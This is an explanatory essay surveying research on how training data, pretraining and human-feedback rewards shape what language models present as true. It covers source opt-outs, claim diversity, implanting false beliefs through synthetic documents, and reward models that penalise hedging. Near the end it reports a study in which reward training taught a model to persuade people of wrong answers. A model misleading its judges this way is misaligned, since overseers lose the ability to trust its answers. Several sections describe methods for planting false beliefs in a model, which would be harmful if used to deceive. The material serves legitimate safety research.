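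The commercial models in the paper are now out of date. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, reports that the team repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 on 38 countries and saw the same pattern. The researchers say they have no evidence that any government was trying to influence AI models, though they expect some to try. A government can benefit from the availability of its text without planning to, because it was already publishing for its own citizens.

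Public institutions can have the same effect. In a smaller test of 41 vaccination schedules used across more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that health authorities also influence what models say, and that this influence depends partly on whether a language is spoken mainly in one country. The influence could well be helpful. A parent who asks in Finnish when a child's next vaccine is due probably wants the Finnish schedule, so it helps if Finland's health authority has written most of the Finnish text on the subject. But propaganda departments benefit from the same mechanism, and the amount of text doesn't indicate which kind of institution wrote it.

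### Which sites keep crawlers out

State-owned outlets often make their articles free to read, partly because they don't face independent newspapers' financial pressures. Many independent papers charge readers, and a growing number also ask AI crawlers to stay away. A site does this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers it wants to exclude and the pages they should not visit, though obeying it is voluntary.

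*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and misinformation sites. The study took its labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets for accuracy and political bias, and looked for rules about 63 AI-related crawlers and similar programs.

| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
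| Have a working robots.txt file | 96.4% | 73.8% |
| Of those, ban at least one AI crawler from the whole site | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named in the file | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Refuse to send pages to two crawlers named for Anthropic and Claude | 16.9% | 9.8% |

The share of reputable sites with such a ban rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Publishers understandably don't want to give away reporting they paid for. But their bans leave the sites with the worst records for accuracy the most open to AI training.

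The study measured what sites allow, but these restrictions may not have changed models much, because developers can keep pages they collected before a ban and can pay for access. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect directly in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. From FineWeb-Edu, the educational dataset described in the previous section, they removed every page from sites that banned any of a list of AI crawlers as of January 2025. This took out 8% of the text, and the sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, science and health. They then trained one model with 1.5 billion weights on the full dataset and another on the reduced one.

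The two models did about equally well. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5% on ten general benchmarks, and the one trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8%. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%. One reason is that other sites republish the same material. The share of documents containing a 50-word passage from the *New York Times* website fell only from 0.354% to 0.267% after the team removed the opted-out sites. A widely reported fact also appears in many places in different words.

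In another experiment, the team took a model trained without the opted-out sites and continued its training with pages from one subject area put back. The medical pages, however, made a noticeable difference on a test of factual knowledge. Fan and colleagues conclude that leaving out major publishers does harm in specialist fields such as biomedical research. They also found that models trained without the opted-out sites did worse on facts taken from tables and lists, and on false claims written to fool a language model. A plausible explanation for the medical result is that fewer people repeat a specialist finding than a news story, so fewer copies remain when the publisher withdraws.

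Both models in this study scored 32.0% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Models that small know so little of what the exam covers that it could hardly reveal a loss of knowledge, which weakens the study's reassuring result. A much larger model might remember details that only one newspaper or journal had printed, so it could lose more.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down, and knowledge that developers remove

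A crawler may find copies of an opted-out article elsewhere, but a great deal of practical knowledge has never been written down, so no crawler can collect it. Suppose a builder learned from her father which bank of the local river has clay that cracks as it dries, and how much straw to mix in to prevent it. She shows her apprentice, who later shows his own. This knowledge may keep a house wall standing, but it never reaches the stage where a filter could reject it, as the farmer's forum post about clover did in the previous section.

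This kind of gap is also hard to measure. Fan and colleagues could compare a model trained with the opted-out pages to one trained without them, but nobody can do that with pages that don't exist. A researcher would have to ask the builder what she knows, write questions about it and put them to a model. Even then, a wrong answer wouldn't show whether the knowledge was missing from the web or the model had failed to learn it.

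Developers deliberately and openly leave out some text, such as instructions for making biological or chemical weapons, so that a model won't know what it says. They do this because the text is dangerous, not because it is unreliable, and an accurate recipe is more dangerous than a wrong one. Training a model to refuse, by contrast, can leave the knowledge in its weights for someone to extract later. Removal has drawbacks too, because a page about how a virus spreads may be as useful to a vaccine researcher as to an attacker, and a model with web access could still find the page later. But a developer can publish its rule for removing text and other people can dispute it, which isn't possible with the missing advice on clay because nobody decided to leave it out.

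### How varied models' claims are

If more people get their information from models that repeat the most common accounts, the less common ones could fall out of use. Researchers call this knowledge collapse. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, looked for signs of it by counting the different claims that 27 models made about 155 topics. Most topics concerned people or events from 12 countries, and some were general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons. They used 200 different prompts for each topic, such as a request for an essay, and collected 1.7 million responses in total.

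They then had Llama 3.1 70B break the responses into separate claims, three sentences at a time, which gave them about 70 million claims. To avoid counting the same claim twice, they used a smaller model to judge whether two claims implied each other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" imply each other, so they count as one claim. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" implies both, but neither implies it, so it counts separately.

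A simple count of the different claims would ignore how often a model makes each one. The team used a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat, called Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of all the statements that make claim *i*. If a model makes four claims equally often, D is 4. If it makes one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, D is only about 1.2. So D is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied.

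A varied source needs a larger sample before its rare claims show up, so comparing samples of equal size would make it look less varied than it is. The team therefore used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how much of each source's full range its sample covered. They then cut down the larger samples until the estimated coverage was the same for all the models.

Newer models were generally more diverse than older ones in three of the four model families, with Qwen the exception. The largest increases came with Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. No model was as diverse as the top 40 Google results for each topic. The search results had an average D of 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 of GPT-5, the most diverse model. The real gap is probably wider, because the search sample covered less of what the web contains. Larger models were less diverse than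 smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more of their training text and rely on it. Models produced more varied claims when the team gave them web pages to read before answering.

These results count against the idea that models are steadily narrowing what people can learn from them. But the measure doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a model that makes things up can score well. Some of the extra variety in small models and some of the variety in the search results may be error. Wright and colleagues recommend considering diversity together with accuracy. They also chose only topics with a reasonably good article on English Wikipedia, which excludes the obscure subjects where models probably lose the most.

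In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) avoided the problem of false claims by counting only valid answers. They asked ten models to write about a well-known person in a given profession, such as a chemist, and compared the names with Wikipedia's lists. All the models together named between 2% and 24% of the people listed, depending on the profession. Einstein was the most common choice of physicist. When asked ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models gave only Euclid's, although mathematicians have at least 200.

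Einstein is a good answer to a request for a famous physicist, and many people on Wikipedia's list aren't famous. Kirsten and colleagues agree that a standard answer is often what the user needs. They worry more about students who would benefit from seeing a second proof, and about the effects of giving millions of people the same example. They also found that models could often give other answers. Asking for several names at once, or for another name after each answer, produced many more valid names. But when the researchers kept asking for new names, 71% of those from one model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid.

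To test whose knowledge the models repeat, Wright and colleagues took topics from eight countries and compared the models' claims with the Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the models reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and for none was the reverse true. Some of this is expected, because the team asked the questions in English. But all eight countries' languages have large, active Wikipedias, so the comparison leaves out smaller languages, which have far less text.

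Giving the models web pages to read didn't solve this problem, because it increased diversity more for topics from the United States than for topics from many other countries. The gain depended largely on how varied the search results were, and the team had searched from the United States.

### Whether models subordinate some groups' knowledge

The legal scholars Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue in *Epistemic Subordination* that findings like these are signs of a single harm, in which generative AI makes the majority's way of knowing the default and treats every other way as a deviation. On their account, most training text comes from an internet dominated by major languages and cultures. Training then mixes this text into billions of weights, from which nobody can separate one group's contribution. Post-training changes what the model says but leaves its underlying picture of the world in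 place. As a result, a minority's knowledge can be in the training data and still hardly ever appear in an answer.

One of Abiri and Towfigh's examples is a religious school that starts using an AI system to plan lessons. The school can choose the books in its library, but it can't build its own foundation model, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require far more text than most minority communities have. They conclude that laws about how people use AI, such as rules for hiring software, come too late, and that the law has to govern training itself.

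To show that smaller languages lose out, the paper cites a benchmark that asks exam questions in many languages. The main text says that the best models get about 70% right in English and 40% in Swahili, but a footnote to the same passage gives 80.7% in English, 57.0% in Yoruba and 58.6% in Wolof. The gap is large in both sets of figures, and it matters to anyone who wants to use a model in those languages. But it is weak evidence that models are missing the knowledge held by speakers of those languages, because a model could answer every exam question in Yoruba and still lack most of what Yoruba speakers know.

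Kirsten and colleagues provide better support, because they found valid answers that models could give but rarely gave unless asked. The default answer therefore matters even when a model can give others, since a user who has never heard of a second proof has no reason to ask for one.

The evidence gives less support to the idea of a single majority default. The plentiful Chinese text includes a great deal from a government rather than from the majority of Chinese speakers. The models' answers also changed with the language of the question, so they had at least two defaults. The claim that training fixes the default permanently is too strong, since 6,400 articles were enough to change how Llama answered questions about China. Abiri and Towfigh themselves point to research on models that consult smaller models, each trained on one cultural group's knowledge and norms, and on training data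 reviewed by members of a community. Giving a model pages to read also made its claims more varied without changing any weights, so training is not the only place to intervene.

Wright and colleagues found that newer models make more diverse claims, a trend that held for most of the models they tested. This only partly answers Abiri and Towfigh's charge, because a model could make twice as many different claims about Ethiopia and still take all of them from English-language sources. A full answer would also have to show that the share from local sources is growing. The study doesn't show whether it is, because it compared English with local sources only across all the models together.

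Leaving unreliable accounts out of a model is often right. A model that gave a rumour about a vaccine the same weight as a clinical trial would be worse for everyone, including the community where the rumour started. But unreliability justifies an omission only if somebody has checked which account is more reliable. Nobody checks when a crawler collects whatever is free, and the evidence on robots.txt files suggests that the free material may be the less reliable part. Better-checked text can also be wrong for a particular place. Countries vaccinate children at different ages, so a model that gives a parent in Finland the American schedule is wrong, however many accurate American pages it learned from.

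## How predicting text turns repeated claims into answers

In the text that developers have collected and filtered, some pages make a claim that others contradict. During pretraining, the model learns a probability for each version. The training loss, a measure of prediction error that training is designed to minimize, determines which probabilities are best.

### What the loss rewards

For a text made up of the tokens *x*₁ to *x*_N, the loss is

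L = −(1/N) Σ ln q(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁),

where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total before averaging. One to which it gave only 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Suppose the same context turns up many times in the text, and continuation *a* follows it in a share p(*a*) of cases. The average loss for that context is

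−Σ p(*a*) ln q(*a*) = −Σ p(*a*) ln p(*a*) + Σ p(*a*) ln(p(*a*)/q(*a*)).

The first term on the right depends only on the text, so no model can change it. The second term equals −Σ p(*a*) ln(q(*a*)/p(*a*)). Because ln *z* is at most *z* − 1, the sum is at most Σ (q(*a*) − p(*a*)), which is zero, so the second term is never negative. It is zero only when q(*a*) = p(*a*) for every continuation. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people wrote each continuation.

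This calculation doesn't take into account whether the text is true. If the world changed overnight and every true sentence in the text became false, the best probabilities would stay the same.

Real models only get close to this minimum. Few long passages occur twice, so a model has to generalize from similar ones. The formula doesn't determine which passages count as similar, or how a model will answer a question that never appears in the text. Other factors can therefore influence its answers, including the source of a claim and how well the claim fits with the rest of the text.

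### An example with 100 documents

Suppose 100 documents discuss whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Sixty are forum posts that all say it does (X). The other forty are journal articles, and thirty of them say it doesn't (Y) while ten say it does. The numbers are invented, and for the sake of the example Y is true.

| Cue before the claim | Documents saying X | Documents saying Y | Best probability for X | Best probability for Y |
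|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A forum post | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A journal article | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If 70% of the relevant training texts state X and the rest state the true answer, Y, a model with no cue about which will follow has an average loss of 0.61 when it gives X a probability of 0.7. A model that gives Y a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.64, so training would push it back towards the majority view.

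Some procedure has to choose the words of an answer from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely continuation, so it gives X every time. Sampling picks each continuation in proportion to its probability, so it gives X about 70 times in 100. Developers can also sample at a lower "temperature", which exaggerates the differences between probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so X comes out about 84 times in 100. A view expressed in 30 documents out of 100 can therefore disappear from the answers, even though the model has learned exactly how common it is.

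A model that can tell forum posts from journal articles lowers its average loss from 0.61 to 0.22, so training favours learning which claims appear in which kinds of source. But this helps a user only if something in her question resembles a journal article, and a casually worded question about knuckles may resemble a forum post more.

### Learning more from some sources than others

A cue might also change how much a model absorbs from a text during training. To test this, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, further trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on material about famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. The definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, meant that xyz was the alias for Cleopatra. The first word was a tag, a random string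 of six characters that represented a source.

In the first training stage, the model saw definitions that each had one of two tags and, in separate documents, questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with the definitions that had the first tag and never with those that had the second. For example, if a definition with the first tag said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers said that xyz was a queen. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag.

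The team then asked questions about the new aliases. The model's answers matched a definition more often when that definition carried the tag that had been reliable in the first stage. Since the tags were random strings, the difference must have come from what the model learned about them in that stage. The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. The team calls this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

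In another version, 95% of the definitions with the first tag were true and 95% of those with the second were false. The model absorbed the first tag's false definitions more than the second tag's true ones, even though questions and answers in its training text contradicted the false definitions. This looks like epistemic authority, since a source's track record counted for more than the evidence about a particular claim.

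One result doesn't fit this account well. When the team asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one. The team couldn't explain this, although the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model learned to discount the unreliable source than that it learned to trust the reliable one.

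The mechanism is also uncertain. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag may change the weights in a direction that also helps with the related questions. The team measured these directions and found the expected difference. The effect also shrank when the model learned from more examples at once, as this explanation predicts, but the model's overall performance fell too.

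"Reliable" in this experiment means useful for predicting other training text, which is different from being true. If hundreds of newspapers print the same ministry script, as in the Chinese data described in the previous section, the script predicts other pages very well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to treat conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings as reliable in this way. They also stress that they used toy data and that the effect still needs to be reproduced with the kind of text that real models learn from.

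One test with more realistic documents found little sign of it. Slocum and colleagues, who trained models on the 450°F cake temperature and other false claims, rewrote their documents to name real, well-known people and institutions, fictional but believable ones, or none at all. The models came to treat the false claims as true to about the same degree in each version. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken some results, though this changed more of the text than swapping names did.

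The two studies could both be right. Krasheninnikov's reliable tag accompanied accurate definitions every time, across about a thousand examples, while a famous institution's name accompanies accurate claims much less consistently in ordinary text. Slocum's documents also all agreed, so a model had no conflict between sources to resolve.

### Training with the web address attached

In standard pretraining, a model sees the text of a page without its web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name in front of each page for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. The model had to predict only the page, not the name.

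A model with 1.6 billion weights trained in this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. An ordinary model trained on the same amount of text averaged 55.7% and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The team had the resources to run each experiment only once, but saw gains at four model sizes and with three datasets.

They then put a web address in front of the benchmark questions. One address was from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and another was from Fact Monster, a trivia site.

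| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

This is the same effect as the journal cue in the example, but in a real model. The weights were the same in every row, and only the apparent source of the text differed. Trivia sites are full of questions followed by short correct answers, so the address may only have indicated what kind of text to predict. The result therefore doesn't show that the model treats Fact Monster as trustworthy. Addresses the team invented to suit each benchmark, such as one for a nonexistent fact quiz, also helped a little.

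Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes and concluded that during training the addresses help mainly by grouping pages from the same source. Later work is consistent with this. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), full web addresses sped up pretraining, but scores for educational quality and labels for topic and format did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels helped, and that combining two helpful kinds didn't help further. Labeling a page "high quality" may therefore teach the model less than labeling it with its source, perhaps because a quality score groups millions of unrelated pages.

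An earlier study, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that mixing junk into the training text greatly reduced how much useful knowledge a model stored. Adding a special token to the useful documents, similar to a website's name, undid part of the damage. The model didn't need to be told in advance that the token marked useful text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that "useful" had yet another meaning in this study, since it depended on how often documents about a subject appeared, and none of these experiments labeled text by whether it was true.

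### How deep a repeated claim goes

Repetition can teach a model to use a claim as well as recite it, which makes its effects more important. As the first section described, the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on invented documents mostly used the false claims in related tasks and kept to them when challenged. In a third test of how deeply the models held the claims, the team checked whether the claims also looked like genuine knowledge inside the model.

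They used linear probes for this. While a model processes a statement, it produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these and uses it to predict whether the statement is true. The team fitted the weights on 200 general-knowledge questions with known answers, then applied the probe to the implanted claims. A claim passed if the probe labelled the falsehood as true and the fact it replaced as false. Most claims passed, but the most blatantly false ones did not.

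But claims that the team had only stated in the model's instructions mostly passed this test too, even though the model often stopped asserting them when challenged. So this kind of probe can't establish on its own that a model treats a claim as knowledge.

The team therefore designed a harder test, training a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They added 20 subjects they hadn't trained it on. They fitted a probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It failed on all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and on three of the five about somewhat earlier events. Those were the most plausible falsehoods, and the model's original training data contained little or no text that contradicted them.

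When the probe picks out a falsehood, this doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. The invented documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording.

Slocum and colleagues also found that models generally adopted a false claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents that repeated it, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. When the team kept the total at 40,000 documents but generated them from fewer prompts, the models still repeated the claim when asked about it directly, but were worse at using it in reasoning, for example to estimate a bakery's costs. Repetition seems to be enough to make a model give the claim as an answer, but seeing the claim in varied settings helps the model reason with it.

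### Documents that call their own claims false

Much text, including work by fact-checkers and historians of medicine, repeats a claim in order to deny it. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn the denial. They invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the story was made up and that nobody should believe it.

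Researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, each on the documents for one claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions about its claim and counted how often it answered as if the claim were true.

| What the model had to go on | Answers treating the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No added documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
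| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

The warnings made almost no difference in training. They worked when the model had the same documents in its prompt, so it was able to use them. Adding a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help much in training either. When the documents also said what had actually happened, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, the figure fell to 39.9%.

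Putting the denial inside the sentence did work. The team wrote new documents for two of the claims, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". After training on these, the models treated one claim as true in 0% of answers and the other in 7%. The second claim was that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, is a dentist. The model denied this when asked an open question, but still tended to write "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence about him, because it had learned from the repeated denials to associate him with dentistry.

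The training loss may explain why the position of the denial matters. With a warning at the top, the model must still predict every word of a story in which Sheeran wins, and storing the story improves its predictions. If the text instead says Sheeran "did not win", the model must also predict the denial right next to the claim. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model could in principle learn both the story and that it is false.

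Mayne and colleagues showed that such a solution exists. Using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on documents full of warnings and on answers to 150 questions about the claim, none of which accepted it. The model didn't accept the claim in conversation, and it predicted new documents of the same kind as well as a model trained without the answers, with a loss of 1.12 for both. But when the team removed the answers and continued training on the documents, the model soon began to treat the eruption as real. The loss was equally low for the model that accepted the claim and the one that rejected it, so something else about training must favour acceptance, though the team doesn't know what.

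Labels that marked a document as fiction, or gave its claim only a 3% chance of being true, failed as denials had. After training on documents with these labels, the smaller model treated the claims as true in more than 97% of answers, up from 12% before. The team found the basic effect in every model they tried, including GPT-4.1.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary pretraining. Models identify Harry Potter as fictional, even though millions of pages describe him without a warning that he is. But many other pages discuss him as a character in a book, and models may learn from those that he is fictional. Retracted scientific papers are a closer match, because a journal often leaves the text unchanged and adds a notice at the top. In rough early trials, Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model identified a paper as retracted when asked about the paper, but repeated its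 findings when asked about the subject. This is only suggestive, since the model may also have been trained on copies from before the retraction.

The wording of a warning may matter too, but there is no good evidence yet that an expert's denial protects a model better than anyone else's. In an informal follow-up on a single claim, a flat statement that the document was false had little effect, while a denial from a credible expert, or attributing the text to a known fiction writer, reduced belief considerably. That would fit the idea that models learn better from kinds of correction that are common in their training data. But a critic pointed out that, with only one claim tested, the model might have learned to disbelieve that claim without learning anything about experts. The experimenter agreed that this and differences in phrasing explained most of the result. Any mention of athletics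 or medals in the warning seemed to make a large difference.

### Making a model believe what is in its prompt

In the experiments so far, a model absorbed claims from training that it would have rejected in a prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to create a single model that would treat any claim in a marked part of its instructions as something it already knew. Such a model would be useful for safety tests, in which researchers may want it to believe, for example, that nobody is testing it.

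They generated about 10,000 false claims and a few hundred documents supporting each one. They then put the relevant claim in the marked place before each document and trained Qwen3-8B to predict only the document. To test the model, they put new claims in the same place and counted the answers that relied on the claim without citing the instructions as its source. An answer beginning "according to the facts provided" counted as a failure, because people don't usually cite a source for what they believe they know.

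On simple questions, the share of successful answers was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the figures were lower for false claims from two public datasets.

These beliefs were shallower than those produced by training on a particular claim. When a user asked the model if it was sure, and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it gave up the claim more often than models trained on that claim alone. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using a claim without citing the instructions, which brought it level with the individually trained models on some tests. They warn that its high scores are harder to trust because this training targeted nearly the same thing that they were measuring.

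They also looked inside the model with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations partway through the model into the words they make more likely. When the original model processed a false claim in the marked place, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared often. In the trained model they hardly appeared at all, much as when a model recalls a true fact. This result is consistent with the model's behaviour, but the method has a weakness similar to that of the simpler probes. Training might remove the signs of disbelief that the lens can detect without removing the disbelief itself.

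In both this experiment and the one on tags, a model learned from many examples to treat text in a certain position or with a certain label as true, and then applied this to claims it had never seen. Developers can therefore train into a model both particular claims and a general rule about whose claims to accept.

### Whether prediction favours truth anyway

One could reply that prediction still favours true claims, because they fit together better than false ones. A model that has learned how bones, joints and inflammation work can use this to predict many medical texts, but it has to remember a false claim about knuckles separately, as an exception. People also tend to make different mistakes, whereas those who get something right agree with one another. If 40 documents give the right date for a battle and 60 are spread evenly over six wrong dates, each wrong date appears in only 10. Greedy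 decoding then gives the right date, even though most of the documents are wrong.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea with small models that he trained from scratch on mathematics. In his main dataset, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the dataset, while in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

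He measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one that his error generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)).

A model that only matched the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The more common method compares the correct solution with only one wrong solution. When there are many possible errors, this makes the model look more accurate than it is, because each error gets only a small part of the probability.

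With random errors, a model with 86 million weights somewhat favoured the correct solutions, scoring 59.0%. With one consistent false rule, the score was 48.8%, and the small shortfall from 50% came mostly from differences in solution length. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solutions on this dataset, though the measure is biased downwards for models that small. Krestnikov then trained models with 418 million to about 3 billion weights and tested them on new problems.

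| How the training text chose its wrong answers | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| From a short list, according to a digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

In the last row, the errors followed a pattern that the model could learn, and the correct answer fell below 50%. It still scored higher than the wrong answer that fit the pattern, so the low figure might mean only that the model was less sure of it. Frequency mattered more. When solutions using a consistent false rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

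These results support a weaker version of the reply. Prediction gave correct answers an advantage when the errors were unpredictable, but generally none when the errors were consistent. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem, where the correct answer kept about 56%. Krestnikov can't say what made that rule different. He is the sole author, and he withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper after better measurements contradicted them. His models are tiny by current standards, and he makes no claims about commercial ones.

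A defender of the reply could object that these datasets leave out the connections between true claims. A false rule in a collection of arithmetic problems conflicts only with the correct solutions printed beside it, whereas a false law of gravity on the web conflicts with pages about satellites, tides and the length of the year. Slocum and colleagues found some support for this objection. Claims that contradicted basic science took hold less firmly in their models, and the probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted fairly well how deeply the claim would take hold.

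But the deciding factor there is how well a claim fits with the rest of the text, which is only sometimes a guide to how well it fits with the world. Advice to bake cakes at 450°F contradicts a lot of recipes but no law of physics, and the models learned to give it. The belief about knuckles in the example also fits easily with other text. The question has only two answers, so people who get it wrong all agree, and hardly anything else they write depends on it.

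Krestnikov's method can't easily test this on ordinary writing, because nobody can list all the false versions of a typical sentence. He ran a simpler test on Wikipedia paragraphs, consistently replacing some names with others, for example every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of both versions showed no preference for the true one. No one has yet tested the harder case, in which a text contains two rival accounts of the same part of the real world.

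## How rewards for preferred or checkable answers shape what counts as a good one

A model that has only learned to predict text tends to give an answer because it is common. Post-training can change this by rewarding some answers over others, but the developer then needs a standard for choosing which to reward. Developers can reward answers that judges prefer, that pass an automatic check, or that meet criteria written by experts.

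### From comparisons to a trained model

Training on judges' preferences usually goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer has a model write two answers to the same question and asks a judge, who may be a paid rater or another model, which is better. After collecting many such comparisons, the developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a number *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to the judges' choices:

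P(judge prefers *a* to *b*) = exp(r(*a*)) / (exp(r(*a*)) + exp(r(*b*))).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so a high reward means that judges would tend to choose that answer over the alternatives. The answer could still be false or bad.

The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high rewards while staying close to its starting point, because the reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those the judges saw. If p(*a*) is the starting probability of an answer and q(*a*) is its new probability, training tries to maximize

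Σ q(*a*) r(*a*) − β Σ q(*a*) ln(q(*a*)/p(*a*)),

where β sets the cost of moving away from the start. The best probabilities are

q\*(*a*) = p(*a*) exp(r(*a*)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(*a*) and put the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β Σ q(*a*) ln(q(*a*)/q\*(*a*)). The previous section showed that a sum of this kind is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The objective is therefore highest when q = q\*.

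A small β turns a slight preference among judges into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to answer "350°F" and "usually about 350°F, but it depends on the cake". The flat answer earns 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the flat answer's probability relative to the hedged one by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the model ends up giving the flat answer 7.4/(7.4 + 1), or about 88%, of the time. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.2 means that judges preferred the flat answer only about 55% of the time. With β at 1, the model would also have given it about 55% of the time.

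Rewards can also correct a common mistake. In the previous section's example, a model gave only a 30% probability to the true answer, that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis. If that answer earns 0.2 more reward than the false one, with the same β, its probability rises to 76%. But if the judges share the mistake and the false answer earns 0.2 more, its probability rises from 70% to about 95%.

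### What human judges rewarded

Early studies found that people often rewarded answers for how they sounded. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 texts, such as news summaries and product descriptions, while another group rated the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

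The team then gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, and compared the crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful checks of a smaller sample. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

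Assertiveness and overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68. This doesn't show that sounding sure raises ratings, because better answers may also sound surer. The mismatch in error counts is stronger evidence, though it relies on the researchers' own judgement of what counted as an error.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in an open reward model and the human comparisons used to train it. They gave the reward model questions about capital cities, followed by openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. In the human comparisons, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters seem to have disliked hedging without particularly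 liking confidence.

The reward model penalized hedging much more heavily than the raters did. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 5.89 predicts that the plain opening would win more than 99% of the time, but raters chose plain texts only about 9% more often than hedged ones. The test may exaggerate the difference, because reward models learn from whole answers and the test used only openings.

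More worryingly, training on approval may teach models to persuade people of wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a reward model built from general human preferences to train a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer. After training, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. People accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training.

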